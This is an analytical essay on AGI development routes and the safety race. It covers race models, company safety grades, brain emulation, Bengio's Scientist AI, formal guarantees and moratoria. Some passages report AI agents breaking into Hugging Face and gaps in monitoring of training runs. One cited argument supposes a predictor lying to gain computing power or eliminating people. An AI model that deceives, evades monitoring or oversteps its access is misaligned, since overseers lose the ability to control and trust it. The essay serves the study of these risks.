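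Outsiders can often tell which route to artificial general intelligence a company is taking. A company that trains language models needs large data centres, and one that emulates brains needs microscopes and tissue. It is harder to find out whether a company skipped a test. An agreement to avoid a route might therefore be easier to monitor than an agreement to be careful on it. Some shortcuts are hard to detect, though. Outsiders couldn't settle whether OpenAI's Astra used looping, because a model with that design can look ordinary from the outside.

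This makes another suggestion by Armstrong and colleagues more useful than their formulas for choosing between routes. They thought people could do little to change how much skill matters within a given technology, but could direct research towards approaches where developers gain little by taking risks.

### When the fast route needs the most money and skill

The argument about selection is strongest when the shortcut requires few resources, because even a poorly funded, careless developer can then use it to beat a more capable one. But the fastest route in 2026 is training large models, which a careless developer can't do without enormous amounts of computing power and people who know how to use it.

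High entry costs reduce the number of competitors, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one developer wrongly goes ahead is 97% with twenty developers and 40% with three. Larger differences in ability also reduce the pressure to cut corners. In the 2013 model with two teams, public capabilities and full enmity, the risk of disaster falls from 83% when μ is 0.5 to 42% when μ is 2 and 19% when μ is 5.

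However, these figures depend on the remaining developers differing a good deal in ability. If the entry cost leaves three companies with similar budgets and staff, their leads will be small, and each will feel the pressure the model describes. The winner would then be a rich and skilled developer that had become careless, even if it started out careful.

More money doesn't necessarily lead to more safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster when AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect to be worse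 off if they succeed.

A high price also fails to deter developers who can pay it. In the model by Han and colleagues, neither threshold for a race with a large, close prize includes the cost of precautions, because the prize outweighs it. An extra charge for taking the fast route would also drop out of the thresholds unless it was comparable to the prize. A developer who expects AGI to be worth trillions of dollars won't choose a slower route to save tens of billions.

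The protection may also be temporary. Unless the first AGI settles the outcome, cheaper computing will keep increasing the number of developers who can act alone, which will worsen the unilateralist's curse.

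## Which developers have taken which route

Race models explain why careless developers might take shortcuts, but only the industry's history can show whether they do. If that history fits the argument's second premise, developers who give little weight to safety should be more common on the fastest route than on slower ones.

### The field in 2020

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to find every project in the world working towards AGI. They found 72 in 37 countries, only 19 of which had more than about 15 full-time staff.

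One survey sorted 72 AGI projects by what each had made public about safety. A project was active if it had dedicated efforts on AGI safety, moderate if it acknowledged the problem without working on it, and dismissive if it argued that the concerns were mistaken. Eighteen projects were active, twelve moderate and four dismissive. The other 38 had published too little to classify.

Fitzgerald and colleagues took these results as a strong sign that neglect of safety was widespread, though they acknowledged that some projects might work on safety without announcing it. Their conclusion depends heavily on the 38 silent projects. If all of these were careless, 42 of the 72 projects (58%) gave little weight to safety, but if they were like the other 34, only 12% did.

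Developers' attitudes to safety didn't match their routes in the way the premise predicts. DeepMind and OpenAI, which went on to lead the fast route, were collaborating on safety research. Soar, a long-running University of Michigan program that models thought largely as explicit rules, was among the projects with no visible interest in safety, but few people would now call its approach a shortcut. Several groups on the brain-like route, which Bostrom ranked as the least safe, engaged with safety. They included the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit in Tokyo, and Brain Simulator II, a small company's project that discussed long-term risks at length.

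In 2020, it was far from obvious which route was fastest. Two of the four largest projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were simulating brains, and both have since ended. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI.

The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the method behind language models, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to study one by one. The survey therefore missed much of what became the main route. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched Alibaba carefully and found no AGI project, but by 2026 Alibaba was one of nine companies in the best-known safety ranking of leading developers. Only three of the nine had a project on the 2020 list: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, then called Facebook. Four of the others (Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) didn't exist yet.

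### Nine companies on one route

That ranking is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence from before 3 June on 37 indicators, graded each company in six areas, and averaged their grades. The scale runs from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A.

All nine companies build large language models. They differ much more in their safety promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to publish safety goals and reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some reports. Some of the policy's commitments apply only if competitors do the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability, including help with biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*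 defines critical capability levels and, since April 2026, lower levels meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

| Developer | Route | Published safety commitments | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Language models (Claude) | Safety goals, risk reports and outside review | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
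| OpenAI | Language models (GPT) | Capability thresholds with safeguards; revision planned | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Language models (Gemini) | Critical and lower capability levels | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | Language models (Muse) | Framework for three catastrophic risks | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | Language models (GLM) | No published framework | D- (0.88) | F |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Language models (Grok) | Framework whose thresholds don't bind release decisions | F (0.65) | F |
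| DeepSeek | Language models (DeepSeek) | No published framework | F (0.47) | F |

The other two companies, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, received a D- and an F.

Every company in the index is on the same route, so the grades can't show whether careful developers tend to avoid it. The institute chose leading companies, and a developer that had rejected language models for safety reasons would probably not be one of them. The table does show that companies with a strong public commitment to safety have still taken the fast route.

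Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the best safety grades, also lead in capability, and officials have considered models from both unusually powerful. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess what the model could do (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Both companies later released these models to the public.

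The grades are an imperfect measure of how much a company cares about AGI safety, because they also depend on openness and on matters such as user privacy, watermarks and military contracts. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. The five companies that answered it have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83 points against 0.58 for the rest. This is probably partly because careful companies are more willing to answer questions, and partly because companies that answer get credit for work that silent companies also do.

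This matters most for the three Chinese companies. None has published a safety framework, but they operate under Chinese regulation, and the reviewers thought their grades largely reflected that regulation. The reviewers also criticized the companies' "complete passivity" in leaving existential safety entirely to the government. That is a fair criticism of their strategy, but a company that follows its government's safety rules doesn't necessarily give safety little weight.

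### Where the companies differ

The companies differ most clearly in the precautions they take. According to the Future of Life Institute, there is no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and xAI has no procedure for deciding what happens to a release when a model crosses one of the company's danger thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies. Eight of them, not including xAI, have conditions for halting development.

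Anthropic and xAI are both moving toward automated research, one of the candidate shortcuts of 2026, but with different amounts of care. Anthropic has set a threshold that it would treat as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The index's reviewers found that xAI had published no data on its models' ability to do AI research.

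Anthropic's plans for that stage include keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. This is a real precaution that a careless developer would probably skip. But if people can no longer follow the research and rely on AI to check it, Anthropic will have taken the shortcut too, though with better safeguards.

Highly rated companies also take shortcuts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared in August, a month after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring, paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models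 behaved as intended.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. A careless rival that skipped monitoring could therefore gain an advantage without changing its route, because it could do about a fifth more of that work on the same computers. The episode also shows that a developer can later add a safeguard it skipped, since OpenAI did so within weeks and went on building the same kind of model.

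Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that leading models differ greatly in how safely they behave as agents, and that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, did worst. Omissions are harder to repair in these models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, whereas a developer can withdraw one that it runs on its own computers. The tracker's results also usefully supplement the index, because they concern what models do and depend less on how much a company discloses.

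The differences between companies also change over time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the change to Anthropic's policy the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place. Leading companies have since said they would support a pause, but only if their competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time and everyone could verify it.

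### Companies looking for another route

If developers' attitudes to safety influence which route they take, the effect should be easier to see among newer companies, whose founders already knew how well language models worked when they chose a different route.

Flourish has made one of the larger bets on brain-like AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) puts the company's value at $2.5 billion as of June 2026. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of the $500 million round. The other investors included Alphabet's investment arm GV, Lux Capital and the healthcare fund Catalio. Former Amazon executive Rob Williams and neuroscientist Thomas Reardon started Flourish in 2025. Reardon played a key part in developing Internet Explorer and later co-founded CTRL-Labs, whose technology Meta uses in a wristband for controlling smart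 glasses with hand gestures.

Flourish plans its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. Its researchers will study cortical columns, groups of neurons that scientists believe are important in how the brain processes information. Flourish hopes the brain has a core algorithm, and these columns are a natural place to look for one.

Flourish says energy use is the reason for its search. It estimates that a server-grade graphics card uses about thirty times as much energy as the human brain to process information, and it wants to cut that energy use by more than a factor of ten. It expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it hopes to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, and it is in talks with a chipmaker about a processor to run the model. It is also working on a way to manage a model's memory that would reduce the data needed for training.

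Flourish has chosen the route that Bostrom ranks as least safe. Continuous learning is also close to what Byrnes would like people to discover last. But if he is right that a wiring map reveals little about how the cortex learns, Flourish's microscope work may yield less than its investors hope.

This route is less clearly a shortcut. It is probably faster than emulating a person, but a breakthrough in five years would come late if language models reach AGI first. Flourish could also matter because the high cost of computing now keeps most careless developers from trying to build AGI, and a design that needed a tenth of the energy would let more of them try.

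The central estimate in the 2026 memo on brain emulation is that $500 million of average neuroscience research would bring AGI forward by about four days. Flourish is looking specifically for results useful to AI, so its effect could be larger.

None of this shows how much weight the founders give to safety. A report on a funding round is unlikely to cover a company's views on catastrophic risk, and Flourish may have plans it hasn't announced. Its choice of route also has a simpler explanation, since one founder is a neuroscientist and energy is a major cost for every AI company.

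Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would make only one product, a safe superintelligence, so that the need to sell other products first wouldn't put pressure on their safety work. They also planned to increase capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The founders gave no technical details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had chosen a slower route or were taking the fast one with less publicity.

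Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs. He considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the physical world works and use that knowledge to plan. This approach is related to JEPA, an architecture he proposed while at Meta. AMI Labs says its goal is controllable and safe AI. LeCun argues that developers can achieve this by building fixed objectives into a planning system as guardrails. He has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival.

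LeCun is hard to place on a scale from careful to careless. Fitzgerald and colleagues gave a project their top rating, "active", if it worked on safety, even if it also called other people's concerns misguided, so AMI Labs might have earned that rating. Byrnes would probably judge LeCun less favorably, because LeCun's planned system seems to fit Byrnes's broad definition of brain-like AI, and Byrnes regards choosing built-in objectives for such a system as an unsolved problem.

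These companies don't form a pattern. One cites energy, another puts safety first without describing its method, and the third rejects language models mainly because its founder thinks they won't work.

### Does carelessness explain the choice of route?

The lowest-rated companies in the index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, fit the premise because they all train language models. The highest-rated companies do too, so knowing how much a company cares about safety is little help in predicting its route.

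One reason may be that people who expect AGI to be enormously powerful have a motive both to build it and to worry about it. In the 2020 survey, DeepMind and OpenAI were in a group of companies that engaged with safety and said they wanted AGI to benefit humanity. Money also contributes, because a rich company can afford both large training runs and a large safety team. Some safety-minded developers also argue that they can do more good at the frontier than behind it.

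The evidence better supports the narrower claim that developers who care less about safety will join the fast route once others have shown that it works. All three companies with failing grades started in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made the potential of language models obvious. However, their grades may be low because they are younger than most of their rivals and have had less time to build safety teams, not because they are careless. More careful founders had also joined the fast route when they started Anthropic in 2021.

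The argument depends on little more than the narrower claim, since one careless developer is enough, but the narrower claim changes where the danger lies. If careful and careless developers are on the same route, a careless one gains its advantage mainly by skipping tests and safeguards. Regulators could require those of everyone without deciding which route is best.

It is hard to infer developers' motives from public records. A company may publish a safety framework because it is worried about its models or because the law requires one. Several companies expanded theirs as American and European deadlines approached, and OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fitted the new rules. A company that publishes nothing may be careless, secretive or just small. The oldest developers also chose their methods before anyone knew which would be fastest, so the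 premise that developers picked language models for speed can't be true of them.

The sample is also small. Nine companies on one route are closer to one observation than to nine, particularly as they copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff. Former OpenAI employees founded both Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The sample may also be missing the developers that matter most. Fitzgerald and colleagues identified six projects that had been active in 2017 but had no public presence until later, and they thought about as many might be hidden in 2020. They could not rule out secret military programmes either. Some hidden projects had probably just not made a website yet, but a developer racing towards AGI with no regard for safety would have good reason to stay hidden.

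## The case for pursuing the safer route first

Most of the developers with the best safety records have taken the fast route. The oldest and most detailed case for avoiding it is the one for pursuing brain emulation instead. Supporters of emulation expected other forms of AI to follow, and hoped that emulated people would have more time and better judgement than ordinary researchers when building them.

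### What a lead would buy

In an ordinary race, a leader who spends a year on safety gives up a year of their lead. Emulation could make that delay much shorter. In Salamon's example, where a four-year lead becomes 4,000 years of thinking time, the emulated researchers could spend a century on one safety problem and lose only about five weeks of the lead.

The argument depends on how fast a simulated brain can run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a much lower limit, about five times human speed, because thousands of chips must stay synchronized. The simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, and all 20,000 or so chips must finish one step before any of them starts the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step. Calculating what the neurons do takes about 11 of those, which leaves nine for passing signals. At ten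 times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, less than the calculation alone needs. More chips would shorten the calculation, but at a hundred times human speed each step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and back.

The number of researchers matters as well. About twenty emulations could run on 1% of the world's AI computing power. At five times human speed, they would together do 400 years of work during a four-year lead, as much as a human staff of 100. All the AI chips in the world could run about 2,000 emulations, equal to a human staff of 10,000.

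Chips designed for emulation might be much faster, and Hanson, whom Eth cites, estimates that emulations would typically think about 1,000 times as fast as people. But on existing hardware, a developer who wants more thinking about safety would do better to hire people.

### Whether emulated people would build safer AI

Eth's argument also depends partly on speed, and partly on who the emulated people would be. Developers could copy unusually able and ethical people, and the copies could improve themselves more easily than anyone with a biological brain. The copies would be wary of changes that might alter their values. Hanson expects most emulated workers to be smarter and more patient than people today, and to make fewer mistakes. On weaker evidence, he also expects them to coordinate better and prepare more for large disasters. Eth argues that if a team of such copies couldn't make AI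 built from scratch safe, ordinary people would be even less likely to succeed.

Emulated people might also help teach values to a later AI. Some methods train an AI on human feedback, and fast emulations could give more of it in a day than people can. Another idea is to connect an AI directly to a human nervous system so that the AI carries out what the person wants. Eth thinks this would be easier with a simulated brain, and that a fast emulation could keep up with the AI.

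Salamon added that an organization could test workers in a way that is impossible with ordinary people. It could start the same person from the same saved state repeatedly, see how they behave in a particular job, and give them only the jobs they handle well. She acknowledged that moral objections might prevent this. Restoring saved copies would also let a dictator keep every worker's goals exactly as they were on a chosen day.

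Eth's 2017 argument rests on comparing emulated researchers with people working without much help from AI. That comparison has since changed, because anyone who could build an emulation in the coming decades would already have very capable AI, which could do much of the same research at a tiny fraction of the cost. Emulated people would then be useful mainly for judging that research, if overseers trusted them more than they trusted the AI. A few slow emulations could do that job, but so could ordinary people.

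### The second transition

Bostrom's main objection is that developing emulation first adds a risk without removing the later one. The structure of the brain limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, so AI built from scratch would eventually be more powerful, and somebody would build it. The world would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulation and then to the more powerful AI, whereas going straight to AI built from scratch involves only one.

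The objection is weaker if emulations make the later transition safer. *Superintelligence 27* gives several of Bostrom's reasons to think they might. The new AI's arrival would be less explosive because the world would already have many fast digital minds. The AI would also be easier to control if its overseers were closer to it in ability. The group leading in emulation would have a longer lead, which might let it develop AI with little interference. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk is unclear once the second is included.

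If the risk of catastrophe is 10% for emulation and 30% for AI built from scratch by ordinary people, as in the earlier example, then going straight to AI built from scratch gives a 70% chance of survival. Going through emulation first gives 90% multiplied by the chance of surviving the later transition to AI built from scratch, so it is better only if that later transition has a risk below about 22%. Emulated people would therefore have to reduce the 30% risk by about a quarter.

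If ordinary people would fail 80% of the time, emulated people would only have to get the risk below 78%. If ordinary people would fail 10% of the time, even a perfectly safe second transition would only break even. This is why pessimism about people's ability to control AI matters so much among the conditions under which Bostrom thought promoting emulation was better. He also thought the case was stronger for someone who worries less about brain-like AI, the second transition and a world of several rival powers, and who would prefer superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

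His remaining condition is that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, because a push for emulation can change the order only if the gap is small. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, describes how over sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders met in Berkeley to look for approaches quick enough to change the order, after many forecasters had begun to expect AGI sooner. Human emulation is decades away and AGI is perhaps five to ten years away, so the condition isn't met. Salamon briefly mentioned another order, in which people use a partly controlled AGI to produce emulations, which then design more advanced AI. That order is still possible, but only if everyone stops improving AI while the emulations are being built.

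### Scientist AI

A safer route that borrowed the tools of the fast one might not be far behind. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, is trying to develop such a route at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI as an alternative to agents, which act in the world to achieve goals. Scientist AI would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities. The paper suggested using it for scientific research, checking the actions of agents, and helping people design more intelligent AI safely.

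Its developers would keep the same kinds of neural network but change the training data and objective. Software would label most sentences as things somebody said and a much smaller number as facts, such as the output of a computer program or a theorem with a computer-checked proof. When the system read that the Earth is flat, it would have to explain why someone had written this, and it would always have to consider the claim being true as one possible explanation. Users could later put a question in the form reserved for facts and get the probability that something is true, whereas an ordinary language model produces what a person might say about it.

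Training would move the system's answers towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probabilities that follow from some starting beliefs and all the evidence in the data. Developers could score the system only on how well it explained a fixed set of past data, never on what happened after it gave an answer. Bengio calls this rule consequence invariance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said that without this rule, a system rewarded for accurate predictions far into the future might lie today to obtain more computing power, or might make the world easier to predict by getting rid of the people in it.

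Before releasing an answer, a separate program would use the same network to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of harm compared with saying nothing, and would withhold it if the increase was above a threshold. The same check could block dangerous actions by other companies' agents. Bengio also wants to build an agent from the predictor, by using it to find the action most likely to achieve a user's goal without causing harm.

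The main result so far is a theorem from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Under certain assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

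Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to give many false assurances of safety that were consistent with each other. Rarity alone wouldn't prevent training from finding such a predictor. Networks that can write a good essay are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training finds them because they predict text well. The theorem therefore compares predictors that do equally well in training. Within such a group, training doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors, but it could do so by accident if they were easier to reach. The theorem assumes a limit on this effect. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect a low limit, but only experiments can show whether real training stays within it.

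The theorem also leaves out several dangers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and agents built on top of the predictor. The predictor's estimates of harm are also no better than its evidence, so an honest system may rate a hazard as safe if the data contain too little about it.

LawZero has yet to demonstrate a working product, but it plans to do so in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio described two experiments that would come before a full-scale system. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it would retrain a large existing model with the new objective, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. A full-scale model would cost billions of dollars. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about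 $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for more. In July it announced that it had received computing resources from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026).

Wiblin, who conducted the interview, says critics object that AI is advancing so fast, and the leading systems cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late. Bengio answers that companies take risks because they don't know how to be both safe and competitive. If a method offered both, companies would have a commercial interest in using it. He expects training to cost about the same as it does now, because any improvement in neural networks would benefit Scientist AI too. He also thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, since training would force it to reason in steps that are consistent with each other. In the meantime, companies could add the predictor to their existing systems as a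 guardrail, which would allow more time to develop the complete design.

This is a better answer than emulation's supporters can give, because a company could adopt Scientist AI without changing its chips or most of its methods. But it depends on claims about capability that nobody has tested at scale. When Wiblin asked why companies weren't investing in the idea if it would make their models more capable, Bengio replied that they were focused on short-term survival and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He has since published it, so the companies' response over the next year or two will be a useful test.

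Bengio's answer also works only for developers who would choose safety if it were cheap. Running a second model of equal size as a guardrail would roughly double the computing cost, although he thinks a specialized one could be smaller. A developer who cares little about safety could leave out the guardrail. The same developer could also use an honest predictor to find actions that would achieve some goal, then carry them out without checking whether they would cause harm. Bengio accepts that some people would do the wrong thing even if a safe method existed, and says governments would still have to regulate them.

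### AI with mathematical safety guarantees

Other researchers want proofs about what a finished system will do, rather than the small probability of failure that Bengio offers. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, set out a general design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Engineers would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe. A program called a verifier would then check a proof that the AI's behaviour stays safe according to the model. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so engineers could let an AI they didn't trust write the proof.

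Writing proofs that a computer can check used to be an obvious obstacle, but AI systems have become very good at it. The harder problem is deciding what to prove. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that proving an AI won't cause harm requires a formula that equals 1 when harm occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and that nobody can write one for matters involving people and society. Scientist AI would instead use a description of harm in ordinary language. If the description was ambiguous, the system would be less certain that an action was safe and would probably refuse it.

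Formal guarantees look more promising where engineers can state exactly what must not happen, as in the control software for a power grid. Even there, a proof covers only what the engineers included in their model of the world, so an attacker who finds something they left out can still cause harm. No developer has produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two supporters of the approach, addressed the problem of faster rivals in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They proposed hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. A careless developer then couldn't run an unsafe system, however quickly they had designed it. This would work if every powerful chip had the restriction, but manufacturers have already sold millions that don't. It would also require an agreement among the countries that make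 chips, which may be harder to get than the proofs.

### What a safe system would have to do

The premise that the first AGI decides the outcome is more plausible if that AGI is unsafe. An unsafe AGI could do damage that nobody can undo, but if a safe one comes first, somebody can still build an unsafe one the following year.

A safe system could stay ahead only by improving at least as fast as its rivals. Suppose its abilities double every twelve months. Two years after it appears, an unsafe system starts at the level where the safe one began, but its abilities double every eight months. The unsafe system catches up four years after its own start. Running checks and withholding answers would tend to slow the safe system, so the precautions that make it safe could also cause it to lose its lead.

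An AI system built by the safer route might not have to stay ahead if it could protect people from a more capable rival. It could find weaknesses in software before an attacker did, or screen orders for dangerous biological materials. But a safeguard protects only the systems where someone installs it, and an attacker needs just one gap. Defence is more likely to work against a rival that is slightly ahead than against one that is improving rapidly.

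The most direct solution would be to stop anyone from building the unsafe system. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the hope is that an emulated person would do this. That person would have to find and halt dangerous projects around the world, including those that governments wanted to protect. Anyone with that much power could also use it to rule. Bengio now thinks a worldwide dictatorship is probably a more likely result of advanced AI than a loss of control over it, so he would not want a single developer to have such a system, even a safe one.

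Scientist AI is safe partly because the predictor does nothing on its own, so it would affect the outcome only through how people used it. They might use it to find a cheaper way to make agents safe, which rivals could copy. Governments might stop a training run if a predictor they trusted predicted that it would probably end in disaster. Both would help with developers who are careless because safety is expensive or because they underestimate the danger, but neither would stop a developer who understood the risk and went ahead anyway.

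### Why a slow route may need a moratorium

A safer route that is behind can still come first if everyone on the faster route stops. This would take a moratorium, an agreed and enforced halt to work on the faster route, that lasts at least as long as the gap between the two routes. If emulation needs another twenty years and the moratorium has a constant risk of collapse, that risk must stay below about 3.5% a year to give even a 50% chance of lasting long enough.

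*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes a shorter halt that begins after AGI exists. In this scenario, governments recognize the danger, stop further AI development, and use the AGI they already have to build emulations in about twelve months. The memo presents this as the best case for funding emulation now, because without a halt, purpose-built AI would outclass emulations before they were ready.

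The memo's estimate that a $100 million grant would save up to 0.3 months is based on rough guesses about the whole field. If AGI is ten years away, everyone working on emulation might spend about $600 million by then and save two months of the later work. The grant would be roughly 15% of the total, so it would account for 0.3 months of the saving. Saving that time helps only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed in the last 0.3 months of the project.

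If *h* is the monthly rate at which the moratorium risks collapse, the chance that it lasts *T* months is *e*^(−*hT*). Finishing a short time Δ sooner raises the chance of success by about *h*Δ*e*^(−*hT*). This gain is largest when *h* is 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(*eT*). If Δ is 0.3 months and *T* is 12 months, the largest gain is 0.9 percentage points. The table shows why the gain is smaller at any other rate.

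| Monthly rate of collapse | Chance that the moratorium lasts 12 months | Gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88.7% | 0.3 points |
| 0.083 (1/12) | 36.8% | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.04 points |

A stable moratorium will probably last long enough without the grant, and a very unstable one will almost certainly collapse too soon even with it. Since the rate is unlikely to be exactly the most favourable one, the memo uses a gain of 0.3 percentage points. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all and a 10% chance that the world could then agree on a halt. It assumes that having emulations in time would then reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in overall risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

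Most of those inputs are guesses, but the calculation implies that someone who wants emulation to come first should care much more about the strength of the moratorium than about a slightly faster start in the laboratory. At the middle rate in the table, halving the risk of collapse raises the moratorium's chance of lasting twelve months from 37% to 61%. That gain of 24 points is about 26 times as large as the gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner.

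The same reasoning applies to Scientist AI, with a better chance of success. If LawZero's method works and a large developer adopts it, the halt might only have to last long enough to finish the design with one or two large training runs, instead of the decades of neuroscience needed for emulation.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No international agreement in force by December 2026 required anyone to stop developing AGI. The United States and China had come closest to a shared position. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September the US announced a regular dialogue between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of a need for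 joint guardrails without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a wider agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will seek this agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. The agreement would cover human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks.

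These are agreements to talk and statements of principle. A moratorium would also need a definition of the forbidden work, inspectors with access to data centres, and a penalty for breaking the rules. A channel for reporting incidents could help, because governments that share information about accidents may find it easier to agree on inspections later.

Bengio proposed starting with a coalition of countries that would fund advanced AI together. Its members would promise to develop AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. They could check each other's compliance, so even countries that distrusted each other might prefer the treaty to having none. Wiblin objected that such a coalition might oppress everyone outside it, or that one member might seize control. Bengio answered that power shared among ten governments is safer than power held by one, and that the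 coalition should eventually grow to include the whole world.

Large projects would be the easiest to police because they need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, but small projects would become harder to police as the halt went on. Suppose training the first AGI would cost $10 billion and better chips and methods halve the cost every year. After ten years, a similar system would cost about $10 million, and inspectors would have to watch thousands of organizations instead of a few. To prevent this, governments would also have to restrict research into better chips and methods, much of which takes place on ordinary computers.

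Secret projects are a problem from the start of a halt. If there are ten and inspectors have a 90% chance of finding each one, they have only a 35% chance of finding them all. A government that runs a secret project can also keep inspectors away from it. This may not matter in a halt of a few months, since a hidden project has little time to catch up, but over twenty years an undetected project could finish.

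Salamon mentioned "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a joke by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. She thought emulated people might escape this law, because they would think faster as computers improved and could keep up with the programs they were watching. Until emulations exist, though, the moratorium would have to be enforced by ordinary people, whose thinking would not speed up.

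## The case for careful developers taking the fast route

No moratorium was in force at the end of 2026, so a careful developer on a slow route could expect somebody else to reach AGI first. Many people who worry about AI have concluded that careful developers belong on the fast route too. Their argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will take the fast route whether or not careful developers do.
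2. Whoever leads on that route will largely shape what follows.
3. Researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make such models safe.
4. A careful leader can set standards for other companies and spend its lead on safety.

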